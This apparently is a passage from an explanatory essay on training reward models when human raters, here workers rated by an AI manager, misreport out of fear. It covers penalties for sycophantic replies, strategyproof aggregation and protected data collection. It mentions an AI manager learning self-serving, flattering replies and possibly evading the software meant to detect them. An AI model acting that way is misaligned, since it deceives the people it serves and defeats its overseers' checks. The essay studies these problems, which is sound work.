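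A safer approach is to record how the company collected each answer, including whether the manager could see it and whether the manager set that person's shifts at the time. A reward model can then estimate the effect of the reply separately from the effect of being watched. In the opening example, it would learn that A is worth 0.5 less than B and that being watched adds 1.0 to A's score. But this works only if who was watched was close to random. If the manager mostly saw the answers of night workers, who might really prefer A, the model would wrongly attribute their preference to being watched. A single correction for everyone would also be too small for the most frightened workers and too large for the rest.

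Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such replies more common. The same calculation for replies that defend the manager gives a penalty of 0.5 for A, which cancels its false lead. The manager would then write A half of the time, as it did before training. That is much better than the 88% expected without the penalty, but candid answers would have reduced it to 12%. The penalty therefore prevents further harm but doesn't recover what the workers wanted. It also requires software that can detect self-serving replies, and training may lead the model to produce ones that the software misses.

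Another idea is to combine people's answers so that they have no reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no labeler can get a model that suits them better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labelers do. A looser version allows a small gain from misreporting. Taking the middle answer illustrates the principle. If five workers want the shop to open at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the middle answer is 8. The worker who wants 10 gains nothing by asking for noon, because the middle answer would still be 8.

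A strategyproof method of combining answers, such as taking the median, protects against people who exaggerate to get their way. But a frightened worker misreports to protect her job, which doesn't depend on how the developer combines the answers. If five workers privately rate their manager at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and each adds 2 points out of fear, the median rises from 5 to 7. A strategyproof method would help with fear only if the company also made sure that nobody could gain or lose anything through their own answer.

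Discarding the answers of everyone who depends on the system can do more harm than keeping them. Suppose 60 of 100 workers badly need their jobs and privately rate their AI manager at 4, while the other 40 could easily leave and rate it at 7. The true average is 5.2. If the first group adds 2 points out of fear, the reported average is 6.4. If the developer discards the first group's answers, the average rises to 7, and the model learns only from the workers who were happiest with it.

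It is better to discard the suspect answers and ask the same people again in a way that protects them. This doesn't take many answers. If workers make 500 choices that the manager can't see and 38% favor A, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 42%, so the developer can be confident that workers prefer B. The 10,000 choices made in front of the manager favored A. If nobody can collect a few hundred safe choices, the developer can still read the suspect answers for complaints that need fixing, but shouldn't use them to reward a model.
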